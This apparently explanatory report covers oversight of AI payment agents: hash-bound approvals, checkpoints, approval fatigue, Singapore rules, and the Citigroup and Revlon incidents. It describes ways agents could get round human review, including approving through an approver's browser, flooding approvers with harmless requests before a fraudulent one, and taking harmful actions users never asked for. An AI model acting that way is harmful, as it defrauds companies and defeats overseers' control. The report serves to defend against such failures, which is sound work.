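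The record should show who called, which number they used, whom they spoke to and what that person said. The agent shouldn't make the call or write the entry. These steps still won't catch a dishonest employee at the supplier. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't prevent collusion or stop an authorised person from being deceived about who will receive the money.

Omar can approve the request, reject it, or change it, for example by paying half now and half after an inspection. A changed payment is a new transaction, so it should go back through the policy check before he approves the final version.

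### Binding the approval to one payment

The payment system can tie Omar's approval to this payment with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the frozen request. Blackburn and colleagues list the fields that should go into it. With invented values, and leaving out a few fields, the calculation might look like this:

```
hash( payer | paying account | supplier | account ending 7745
      | 48200.00 | EUR | bank transfer | hash of invoice 7731
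      | request R-318 | valid from | valid until )

= 9f2c41...
```

The real calculation would use full account numbers. Omar sees the readable details and approves their hash. Just before paying, the system recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send to the bank. If somebody has changed even one digit of the account number, the hashes won't match and the approval won't apply. A second, otherwise identical payment has a different request number and therefore a different hash.

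The data must be formatted the same way for both calculations, because "48200.00" and "48,200" would produce different hashes. *CAVA* (2026), a design for verifying what agents do, translates each action into standard fields, then attaches approvals to the hash of the result. The translation needs careful testing, because if it left out the account number, Omar's approval would cover a payment to any account.

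A hash doesn't prove that Omar's screen showed the right details. A compromised computer could show him the old account while asking him to approve the hash for the new one. Blackburn and colleagues note that specialists call this the "what you see is what you sign" problem. Omar's device should therefore generate the details it shows him from the same data as the hash, and the agent shouldn't be able to control that device.

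The approval also needs an expiry time, because the facts behind it can change. If the example company releases payments each morning, Omar's approval might last until noon the next day. The credential that releases the money can expire much sooner. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, the system issues it only after the approvals are in and the final checks have passed, and it works once and lasts seconds or minutes.

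*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a control system for financial agents that issues two classes of receipts and limits which parts of the system can use each class, so that an agent can't present a receipt for one purpose as permission for another. In the invented company, a record of the phone check should satisfy the rule about changed bank details but never count as Omar's approval of the payment.

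The company also needs proof that Omar himself approved the request, because an agent that can operate his browser could click the approve button for him. For higher-risk requests, Biometric Update recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that also tests whether a live person is present. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a person unlocks on their own device, for example with a fingerprint. The payment system can include the hash in the data that the passkey signs, so the tap approves this specific payment instead of just logging Omar in. The tap still doesn't show that he read the request, and approvers often pay less attention as the number of requests grows.

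### Signed mandates and company authority

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses some of the same tools for purchases, and calls the customer's signed statements mandates. *Introduction and Taxonomy*, an online overview of agent payments, lists separate mandates for the customer's intent, the cart and the payment. According to Blackburn and colleagues, the protocol uses hashes and keys to tie mandates to the contents of a transaction. They also cite later work by Lan and others that adds single-use enforcement, because an agent handling several requests at once might otherwise use the same mandate twice.

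A signed mandate is good evidence that a customer agreed to a purchase. When she is spending her own money, her agreement is most of what is needed to authorize the payment. Omar is spending the company's money, so his signature on a mandate for €48,200 would show that he agreed, but not that the company allows him to approve that much.

*Provable Authority* describes a system that keeps a versioned record of who may act for an organisation, for what purpose, up to what amount and with how many approvers. The system checks the current version just before a payment. The payment can go ahead only if ten conditions hold, including valid authority, fresh evidence, reserved capacity and a matching hash.

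Suppose Omar signs at 11:00 and moves to another department at noon. His signature is still genuine at 14:00, so a system that checked only the signature would make the payment, while one that also checked his current authority would stop and find another approver.

The stricter check takes more work to install. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that not all existing bank interfaces accept their credentials, so a company may need an adapter between its system and the bank. All five authors are ChainIT executives, and they describe a design but don't measure how much fraud it prevents or how many legitimate payments it delays. The invented company may not need the whole protocol for internal approvals, because its payment system can look up Omar's limit directly. The protocol would be more valuable if the bank wanted to verify his authority itself.

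### When nobody answers

If Omar doesn't answer by the deadline, the payment should stay unpaid and the request should go to a deputy. The deputy needs their own login and enough authority to approve the payment, and must not have been involved in the original request. If Omar lent a colleague his phone and PIN to approve the payment, the log would wrongly name Omar as the approver, even if the colleague's decision was sensible.

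If no deputy is available either, the request has to wait. In the invented case, the €48,200 invoice accrues no interest until it is overdue, then accrues 8% a year, or about €10.56 a day. From then on, waiting another day is worth the interest if it lowers the chance of losing the whole sum by more than about 1 in 4,600.

Waiting can be much more expensive if, say, the supplier refuses to deliver a part that a factory needs tomorrow. The company should decide in advance who can approve an emergency payment, perhaps two people from a short list of directors. They could answer outside office hours and move the request to the front of the queue, but should still insist on the call to the supplier. Fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent, so an emergency process that skips this call would help them. Someone who wasn't involved should review each emergency payment the next day.

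The agent shouldn't get extra power because a payment is urgent. Biometric Update argues that a system should refuse a forbidden call whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it.

An emergency may also involve the agent itself. If the invented company suspends ap-agent-07 because somebody may have tampered with it, the payment system should pause any approved payments it hasn't yet released, since Omar might have decided differently had he known about the possible tampering.

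### Paying once and closing the record

After a person approves a request, the system checks it again before making any payment. In a hypothetical example from Biometric Update, an employee asks for access to a customer's dashboard. Once the designated approver agrees, a separate service takes the details from the stored request, not from the agent. It checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If the employee has stopped working with that customer, the process pauses for review.

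The payment system should do the same for the invented invoice. It should check that the supplier's account hasn't changed again, that Omar still has authority and that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime. It then sends the instruction to the bank, and this is where a lost reply can cause trouble:

```
13:58:31   approved    omar, passkey, hash 9f2c41...
13:58:33   rechecked   rules met, hash matches
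13:58:34   sent        release credential used, bank key R-318
13:58:44   unknown     no reply from bank
14:06:10   found       bank has one payment with key R-318
14:06:11   accepted    EUR 48,200.00, inv 7731
```

At 13:58:44 the company can't tell whether the bank received the instruction. If the system sends it again as a new payment, the supplier may get €96,400. Blackburn and colleagues want the system to ask the bank what happened before it submits anything else. It can do this with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognise a repeated instruction and return the earlier result. If the bank doesn't support such keys, somebody has to look for the payment in the bank's records.

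It's safer for the system to mark the release credential as used before it sends the payment instruction, unless it can do both in a single step. A crash between the two steps may then leave the invoice unpaid, but that is usually easier to put right than the result of a crash after sending the instruction first, which may leave a usable credential for a payment that has already gone out.

People also have to know that the outcome is uncertain. If Dana's screen showed "failed", she might pay the invoice by hand on the bank's website. The screen should show "outcome unknown, do not pay again", and the invoice should stay locked until the bank answers.

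Biometric Update suggests testing the same access request in three ways. In the first test, the designated approver agrees, and Emily should get access. In the second, the agent tries to grant access directly, and the system should refuse. In the third, the reply is lost after the system has saved the request, and a retry should return the original tracking number without creating a second request. A finance department could run the same tests with small payments between its own accounts and add one in which the bank's reply is lost.

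The record should stay open until the outcome is clear, because the bank may not accept a payment that Omar has approved, and the supplier may not have the money even after the bank accepts it. If the payment comes back a week later, the company should add a linked entry and leave the original unchanged. If Omar rejects the request, closing it should release the reserved capacity, but the invoice should stay locked until somebody deals with his reason.

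### How SAFR handles escalation

SAFR applies similar ideas to many financial actions, including trades, credit decisions and payments. According to Boksic, eight industry members worked on it with MAS, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR is voluntary, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it isn't regulatory guidance.

Under SAFR, every proposed action passes through a checkpoint before it happens. The checkpoint confirms which registered agent proposed it, then compares the action with controls that can come from company policy, regulations, product rules or a user's mandate. Some controls are fixed tests such as exposure limits, while others assess the quality of the agent's evidence and may give only a probability.

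According to Fintech News Singapore, the system can respond in four ways. It can execute the action automatically, reject it, send it for human review, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe". Observing would suit a transfer between the company's own accounts, but it's a poor choice for money going to a new account outside the company, because monitoring won't bring the money back. The framework has no separate outcome for a request that is only missing a fact, so a firm would have to decide who receives a request that needs just a phone call to fill the gap.

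Boksic lists five factors that guide the choice: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The hypothetical €48,200 payment should go to a human because it is large, hard to reverse and addressed to a new account. The firm also needs a record of what its agents normally do so that it can recognise an unusual payment.

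SAFR's audit log must be tamper-evident and append-only. It must contain the governance envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. For an escalated payment, the firm should also record the approver's name and a copy of what they saw. The timings could then show, for example, that the approver, Omar, had the request open for four seconds.

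Firms can build the checkpoint into the agent, so that it produces a governance record before each action, or put a gateway in front of existing agents to intercept their requests. A gateway seems better for payments because it doesn't rely on the agent to start the check, but it must be able to block requests. *CAVA* distinguishes systems that only observe an agent from those that can block it, so that firms don't mistake monitoring for control.

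The SAFR report includes use cases from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, OCBC and others. Rajah & Tann Asia mentions improved efficiency in payments and treasury work but gives no figures for bad payments stopped or good ones delayed. MAS has also released an open-source version that firms can experiment with (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*).

An internal checkpoint does little to reassure the bank that receives the instruction. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that outsiders can't inspect the limits such a system enforces, and proposes that firms publish a profile of what each agent may do and how well they have tested it. MAS is planning a "know your agent" protocol for a similar purpose, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. It would show a bank who an agent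 is, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, and how reliable it is. For the invented invoice, the bank would learn that ap-agent-07 may normally pay up to €10,000. To accept an instruction for €48,200, it would also need proof that Omar had approved this payment.

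## Why human approvers miss bad requests

In the invented case, Omar can still approve a fraudulent payment after the payment system has frozen the request for €48,200, sent it to him and shown him the source of each fact. He may have eighty other requests to get through, or too little information to judge this one. He may trust the agent because it's nearly always right, or assume that a colleague has already checked the account. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

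### A day in the queue

In an invented example, a larger company's agents submit 4,000 payments a day, of which 4 are bad, meaning fraudulent or mistaken. The policy check escalates 90% of the bad payments and 2% of the good ones:

```
bad payments escalated        4 x 90%   =   3.6
good payments escalated   3,996 x  2%   =  79.9
requests for approvers                     83.5
share of requests that are bad              4.3%
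review time at 6 minutes each               8.4 hours
```

The approvers get about 84 requests a day, more than one person can review in eight hours, and about 96% of the requests should be approved.

If the policy check escalates 90% of bad payments and approvers catch 80% of those, the company stops 72% of all its bad payments. If approvers catch only 20%, it stops 18%, and escalating every bad payment would only raise that to 20%.

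*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a company that escalates more actions out of caution can become less safe, because each escalation uses up some of the reviewer's attention. It treats attention as a limited budget and concludes that the safest escalation rate is below 100%. The table applies this idea to the invented company, assuming that approvers do worse as their queue grows.

| Policy check escalates | Requests a day | Review time | Approvers catch | Bad payments stopped |
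|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of bad, 0.5% of good | 23 | 2.3 hours | 80% | 64% |
| 90% of bad, 2% of good | 84 | 8.4 hours | 50% | 45% |
| 99% of bad, 10% of good | 404 | 40 hours | 20% | 20% |

The company stops the fewest bad payments with the check in the last row, even though that check finds the most. This result depends on the catch rates, which are invented. If the company had enough trained approvers to keep the catch rate at 80%, it would stop 79% of bad payments with this check, more than with either of the other two. This would also take forty hours of work a day. The company therefore needs to know how quickly its approvers' attention declines.

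### Too many requests

Anthropic measured this for programming before it made auto mode's classifier the default reviewer in Claude Code in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

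The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the tester and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a payment had to pass both reviewers, the testers would have added only six catches to the classifier's 937.

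Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as approval requests accumulate. But part of the decline may have another explanation. Testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth faster than those who read them, so careless testers may be overrepresented among the late prompts. In its article, Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

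Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low overall catch rate, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Giving them fewer prompts might have brought the catch rate back up to 17%, which is still very poor.

Using the 13.6% figure in the invented payment example would be a mistake. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial interest in showing that users could do without prompts. The testers were coding in a test environment and had little to lose if a command destroyed something. Treasury staff approve payments as part of their job and may have to explain a loss, which should make them more careful. But the command in the study was clearly dangerous, while a good fraudster's invoice looks like any other. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's figures, accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts but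 points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

Data from real use gives the experiment some support. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

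People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which asked 34 participants to approve or refuse an agent's actions one at a time. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%) and refused about 60%. That refusal rate is more than four times the catch rate of about 14% in Anthropic's study, so the lower rate isn't a fixed human limit. Each participant saw seven bad requests, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one. People may look harder when they have recently found something wrong, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the gap.

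Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often switching off prompts leads to one. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A finance department with an overloaded queue might similarly raise the agent's limit until the requests stop.

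Attackers can exploit fatigue too. NIST warns that agents which ask for permission too often train people to click "allow", a problem it calls "consent fatigue". It compares this to an attack in which someone who has a victim's password sends repeated login notifications until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. A fraudster who could influence a payment agent might have it submit thirty harmless requests that need approval, followed by a fraudulent one. A cap on each agent's escalations per hour would help, as long as the system holds the excess requests rather than letting them through.

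The obvious remedy is to escalate fewer requests, but then some bad payments never reach a human. In the invented table, moving from the second row to the first cuts review time by about six hours a day but doubles the number of bad payments that get past the policy check, from 0.4 to 0.8 a day. The company can reduce that number by choosing carefully which requests to stop escalating. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests considering whether an action is reversible instead of treating all actions of one type as equally risky. If an approver no longer has to spend six minutes on a transfer between the company's own accounts, they can use that time to check a new supplier.

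### Approving a plan instead of each payment

Asking for one decision about a whole plan also reduces the number of requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of single permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue.

The difference between 3% and 39% doesn't prove that people catch more danger in plans. A plan is a draft, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes, so the rejections can include people who only wanted the steps in a different order as well as people who spotted a serious danger. To compare how well people catch danger in plans and prompts, Anthropic would have to plant a dangerous step in some plans, as it did with the prompts.

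Approving actions in advance also means deciding before seeing what the agent does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, some participants wrote rules beforehand for what their agent could do. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. The estimate is rough because the sample is small (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). Participants with rules also approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that still came to them for approval, though those may have been the hardest to judge.

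A rule such as "pay known suppliers" covers actions that nobody has thought of yet, so for payments the company should require a plan that lists each one. In the invented company, Omar could approve the day's payments at nine in the morning, with the supplier, account and amount fixed for each. Any later change to a payment would send it back through the policy check.

Plans work best when the payments belong together, such as a dozen invoices for one building project, because Omar can compare them with the project's budget. Eighty unrelated invoices are as hard to review in a plan as they were in the old queue, and one click now approves them all. An incident at Citigroup showed the danger of letting one click cover too many things.

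### Too little information

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had separate fields for the trade's value and the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, creating an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The UK's two main financial regulators fined the firm and described the morning minute by minute, each in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. No AI agent was involved, but the trader faced the same sort of screen as somebody who approves an agent's requests.

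| Screen or control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Value field | Read −58,000,000, because a price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price |
| Warning pop-up | Listed 711 messages, with 18 visible unless the trader scrolled |
| Hard blocks, which no trader can override | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft blocks, which a trader can override | The trader overrode all of them with one click |
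| Final confirmation | Gave a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" |
| Controls in the execution system | Rejected 7 orders and suspended another 242, worth $163 billion |

The trader checked the value field and saw the number they expected, apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value. One of the 711 messages should have warned that the whole order exceeded $100 million, but without the price feed it showed only that the system couldn't find the total. That message was also at the bottom of the list.

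About eleven minutes after sending the order, the trader checked a separate system that tracks the desk's risk and saw that the desk was rapidly losing its expected position. They cancelled the order at 09:10, fourteen minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The firm lost $48 million and paid fines totalling about £61.6 million.

Better information would have helped with the value field and the list of warnings. It's less clear that it would have helped with the final confirmation, which showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, because the trader had stopped reading by then. A company needs to show people the right number, but it can't rely on that when the mistake would be very large.

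The hard blocks didn't depend on anyone reading a warning. They stopped more than half of the order by value, although Citigroup had set them high, at $2 billion or 200 million shares for each stock. In London, the firm had no hard block on the total value of an order. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one there eleven days after the incident, with a limit of $4 billion.

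A hard block stops legitimate trades above the limit as well as mistakes, so firms tend to set the limit high. A $4 billion limit is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. It would catch another $444 billion mistake but miss one of $580 million, which somebody could make by typing an extra zero. The invented company could set a hard limit for absurd amounts and require human approval for large amounts below it.

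With AI agents, the request may also lack the information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* blames uninformative prompts in 31 of its reports. These prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. One command looked like a routine setup step, but approving it let the agent run whatever code was in the setup script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. The invented payment to a new account, for example, looks suspicious only when the approver also sees an email that arrived two days earlier.

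The remedy is to show the approver the likely effects and the verified facts, as Omar's screen does for request R-318, but this makes the request longer to read. If the extra evidence raised the review time from six minutes to ten, the hypothetical queue of 84 requests would take about 14 hours a day, and the shortage of time would get worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. The screen should therefore start with what triggered the escalation, such as the change of bank details, and leave the rest for approvers who want it. Missing data should block the payment, as it does in LeanGuard.

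### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. Even a well-rested approver with all the documents open can barely look at them because the last two hundred requests were fine.

Approvers in the hypothetical queue have good reason for this trust. Somebody who approved everything without reading it would be correct about 96% of the time. They would also get little feedback on their mistakes, because a fraudulent payment may go unnoticed for weeks, until the real supplier asks for its money.

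Warnings that are usually wrong encourage the same habit. In November 2020, eighteen months before the $444 billion order, another Citigroup trade went wrong after a trader closed a pop-up about price limits. According to the PRA, the trader indicated that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. This time, a software update had applied the wrong limit to the firm's own trades. The loss was minor.

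Trust and fatigue are hard to separate in practice. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from greater trust in the agent. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, which suggests that fatigue wasn't the only cause. They may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the commands, or cared little about a test environment.

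One remedy is to plant test requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If the invented company added eight fake bad requests a day, approvers would see about 92 requests, of which nearly 13% would be bad instead of 4%. Approving everything would then be a less safe strategy. Approvers would also learn the same day which fake requests they had missed, without waiting for a supplier to complain.

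Planted requests also measure the catch rate, which the company can't calculate from real fraud because it doesn't know how much it missed. Eight a day for twenty working days gives 160 tests. If the approvers caught 80% of them, the true rate would probably be within about six percentage points of that. For a single approver who received 40 of the tests, the margin would be about twelve points, so a small difference between two approvers could easily be chance.

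Reviewing eight fake requests a day takes 48 minutes, at six minutes each, and writing convincing fakes takes more time. The fakes should resemble the frauds that the company fears, including some with a recent change of account and an ordinary amount, because a ridiculous amount would test only whether approvers are paying attention. The payment system must make it impossible to release the fakes, whatever the approver clicks, and somebody has to make sure that an approver's phone check doesn't alarm a real supplier.

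Approvers should know that the tests exist. If managers discipline them for every miss, they may resent the tests and put their effort into spotting test requests instead of fraudulent ones. Asking what the missed requests had in common is more useful. For example, if nobody noticed the changed accounts, the approval screen probably needs fixing.

A company can also make approvers do a small part of the check themselves. Before approving a payment to a new account, Omar might have to look up the old account in the supplier's record and type its last four digits. That gives him a reason to open the record before he reads the agent's recommendation. But approvers can also start doing this step without thinking, so the company should reserve it for the requests where it matters most.

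### Reliance on other checkers

The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the appeal decision on Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment, explains how the error got past three people. Citibank administered a loan to Revlon for the lenders and meant to send them only interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account to keep it at the bank.

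The bank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. A contractor in India entered the payment, his manager checked it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. By default, the software sent such payments out of the bank. To keep the principal inside, staff had to set three fields to the internal account. They set only one, and all three people believed that this was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but not the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning seemed normal.

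The second and third reviewers could have caught a typing error, but they shared the same mistaken belief about the software, and nobody was assigned to check where the $894 million would go. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same belief wouldn't have helped.

Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. The appeal court found that the rule that had let the lenders keep about $500 million didn't protect them, because their managers had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't yet due. The docket of *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* lists settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022, more than two years after the payment.

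Reviewers may also take less care because they expect somebody else to catch mistakes. The Revlon case can't settle whether that happened, because it doesn't show how carefully each of the three would have worked alone. The invented company can calculate how much it would matter. Suppose one approver working alone catches 80% of bad requests. Two approvers who keep up that standard, and whose misses are unrelated, catch 96%:

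```
both stay at 80%        1 - 0.20 x 0.20  =  96%
both relax to 60%       1 - 0.40 x 0.40  =  84%
both relax to 55%       1 - 0.45 x 0.45  =  80%
both relax to 40%       1 - 0.60 x 0.60  =  64%
```

If two approvers each relax until they catch only about 55% of bad requests, the company pays for twice as much review and gets no benefit. Below that rate, two approvers catch fewer bad requests than one working alone. If they also tend to miss the same requests, as the Citibank staff did, the benefit disappears at a catch rate above 55%.

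The company could plant bad requests to test whether approvers miss more of them when they believe there is a second check. It would tell approvers that they are the only check on some requests and one of two on others, assign requests to the two conditions at random, and compare the catch rates.

The remedy is to give each reviewer a different job. In the invented case, one person could confirm the account with the supplier while another compares the invoice with the order and delivery record. Each should record a finding, such as "supplier read out the new account", before seeing what the other decided. Then neither can assume the other has done the check for them. A reviewer whose only task was to confirm the total leaving the bank would have had a much better chance of catching the mistake in the Revlon payment, provided the software could show that total.

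Two six-minute reviews of every request would take the invented company nearly 17 hours a day. Giving only the ten riskiest requests a second review would add just one hour to the first round. The shorter queue would also help reduce the second reviewer's fatigue.

People may also rely on monitoring teams as a check. On the morning of Citigroup's $444 billion order, the team that normally watched the firm's own automated trades was on leave, and a desk that usually watched clients' trades was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. While the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why.

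The trader found the mistake before either of the two teams that were supposed to be watching. The second team, whose system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, did not email about the problem until twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The covering desk also shows a risk of rotating approvers, which companies might do to reduce fatigue. Omar, who has dealt with a supplier for years, may notice an odd invoice that his replacement would miss. But splitting the invented queue between two approvers would give each about 42 requests, fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst, though six-minute payment reviews may tire people differently from coding prompts. Rotation also makes it harder for an approver and a fraudster to cooperate for long. A company that rotates approvers should train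 them on the same queue and hand over the open questions along with the requests.

### What an approval rate can show

The share of requests that approvers accept is the most convenient number for a manager, but it doesn't by itself show how carefully they review requests. Anthropic says its 97% approval rate is high enough to suggest that many users click through reflexively. They may, but if 97% of the prompts were harmless, a user who judged every one perfectly would also approve 97%.

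In the invented queue, the approval rate barely distinguishes a good approver from a bad one. Assuming that nobody rejects a good payment, the rates would be:

| Approver | Approves |
|---|---|
| Catches every bad request | 95.7% |
| Catches 80% | 96.6% |
| Catches 20% | 99.1% |
| Never rejects anything | 100% |

Over a month, the difference between the second and third rows would be noticeable, at about 58 rejections against 14. But the company doesn't know how many bad requests there were. If fraud fell from four bad payments a day to one, a perfect approver would approve 98.9% of requests and look almost as careless as the approver in the third row.

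A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, and so is a large difference between approvers who get a random share of the same queue. Other useful evidence includes how long each request was open and whether the approver looked at the supplier's record. A four-second decision can be reasonable if the approver has already discussed the request with a colleague, but a month of four-second decisions can't be.

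Such records are useful only if firms review them. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, including in the system that the trader used in 2022. A weekly count of overrides for each warning would at least have shown which warnings people always dismissed. The firm could then have fixed those warnings, removed them or turned them into hard blocks.

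Setting a target for rejections would be unwise. An approver who is short of the target can easily find good invoices with something slightly wrong and reject them, which delays payment to the suppliers. The catch rate on planted requests is a better target. An approver could raise it by rejecting requests at random, but this would also hold up good payments, which the company can count.

Poor review also weakens the record of who was responsible. NIST notes that companies ask for human approval partly to support accountability, and that thoughtless approvals undermine it. In the invented case, Omar's passkey would prove that he approved the €48,200. But if he had two hours to answer 84 requests that day, he had less than a minute and a half for each. Whoever gave him that queue should also have to account for the approval.

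## What financial regulators and standards bodies ask for

The invented company gave ap-agent-07 its own identity and sent the €48,200 request to Omar because both steps made sense, but the law may not have required either. Much of what regulators have written about AI agents is guidance. Most of the binding rules predate them, and many apply only to banks, brokers and other financial firms. This company's business is buying parts, so those rules would cover its bank but not the company.

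### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

MAS, Singapore's central bank, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, which includes AI agents according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of new regulation. Departing from MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS may take it into account when assessing how risky a firm is.

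MAS expects financial firms to meet Sections 3 and 4 of its AI risk management guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The first phase covers the board's responsibilities and the systems for finding and assessing AI risks. The second phase includes human oversight, testing and cybersecurity, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. A bank could therefore have a complete list of its AI agents a year before MAS expects it to meet the guidelines on human oversight.

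Under the guidelines, firms have to keep an inventory of their AI that includes the approved uses and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. This is the closest the guidelines are reported to come to addressing agent identity. The inventory would help an investigator find an agent's owner, but a bank could list an agent correctly and still let it log in as an employee. None of the three newspapers mentions a requirement for agents to have their own credentials.

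The guidelines also appear to let firms decide which actions need a human's approval. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the draft version, says that firms should set up controls on human oversight and review them regularly. The strength of the controls should depend on the risk, including how much autonomy the AI has. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, but probably not for an agent that can send irrevocable payments.

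MAS is firmer about vendors, holding financial institutions accountable for AI that somebody else built or runs. An institution that can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. So if a vendor swapped the model behind a bank's payment agent overnight, the bank would still be accountable, although it might recover money from the vendor under the contract.

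MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what else firms need for agents, so more specific guidance may follow. Two days after MAS issued the guidelines, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, listed identity, authority and permissions among the controls that agents need, according to Tan. SAFR, MAS's framework for checking agents' actions, is voluntary, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS hasn't committed to making it mandatory.

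### Singapore's framework for agents

Another Singaporean body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has written much more specific advice. IMDA regulates the country's media and telecoms and promotes its digital economy. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary and addresses any organisation that wants to deploy agents, so both the invented company and its bank could use it. Version 1.5, from May 2026, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

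The framework recommends that every agent have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. A central system should issue and track these identities. The record should also show the capacity in which the agent acted, such as independently (standing authority) or for a particular user (delegation).

Each identity should be tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is risky for accountability. If a hypothetical agent, pay-sub-02, is tied to ap-agent-07, the register also needs an entry tying ap-agent-07 to a person or department. Otherwise, an investigator can trace pay-sub-02's actions only to another program, which can't be held accountable.

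IMDA also says that users generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and that agents shouldn't be able to transfer their authority by default. The second recommendation would make sub-agents harder to use, since the company would have to authorise each hand-off explicitly. For payments, the extra work seems reasonable.

The framework calls for human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and gives making payments as an example of an irreversible one. The better reading is that a company should choose a payment threshold it can defend, although the literal wording would send every payment to a human. Elsewhere, the framework describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, and it says constant oversight is impractical at scale.

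The framework recommends denying an action by default if nobody is available to approve it or the company has no approval policy for it. It also recommends controls in the surrounding system over instructions in a prompt. When IMDA applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, it advised against using the software in its default form in systems that handle financial transactions.

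Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. IMDA suggests including data such as a confidence score. A score from an independent fraud check might help, but Omar would mainly learn from the paying agent's score how sure the agent is of its own work, which could make automation bias worse. For high-risk actions, a company can require approvers to write a justification first. This slows down reflexive clicking, but only if approvers don't paste in a standard sentence.

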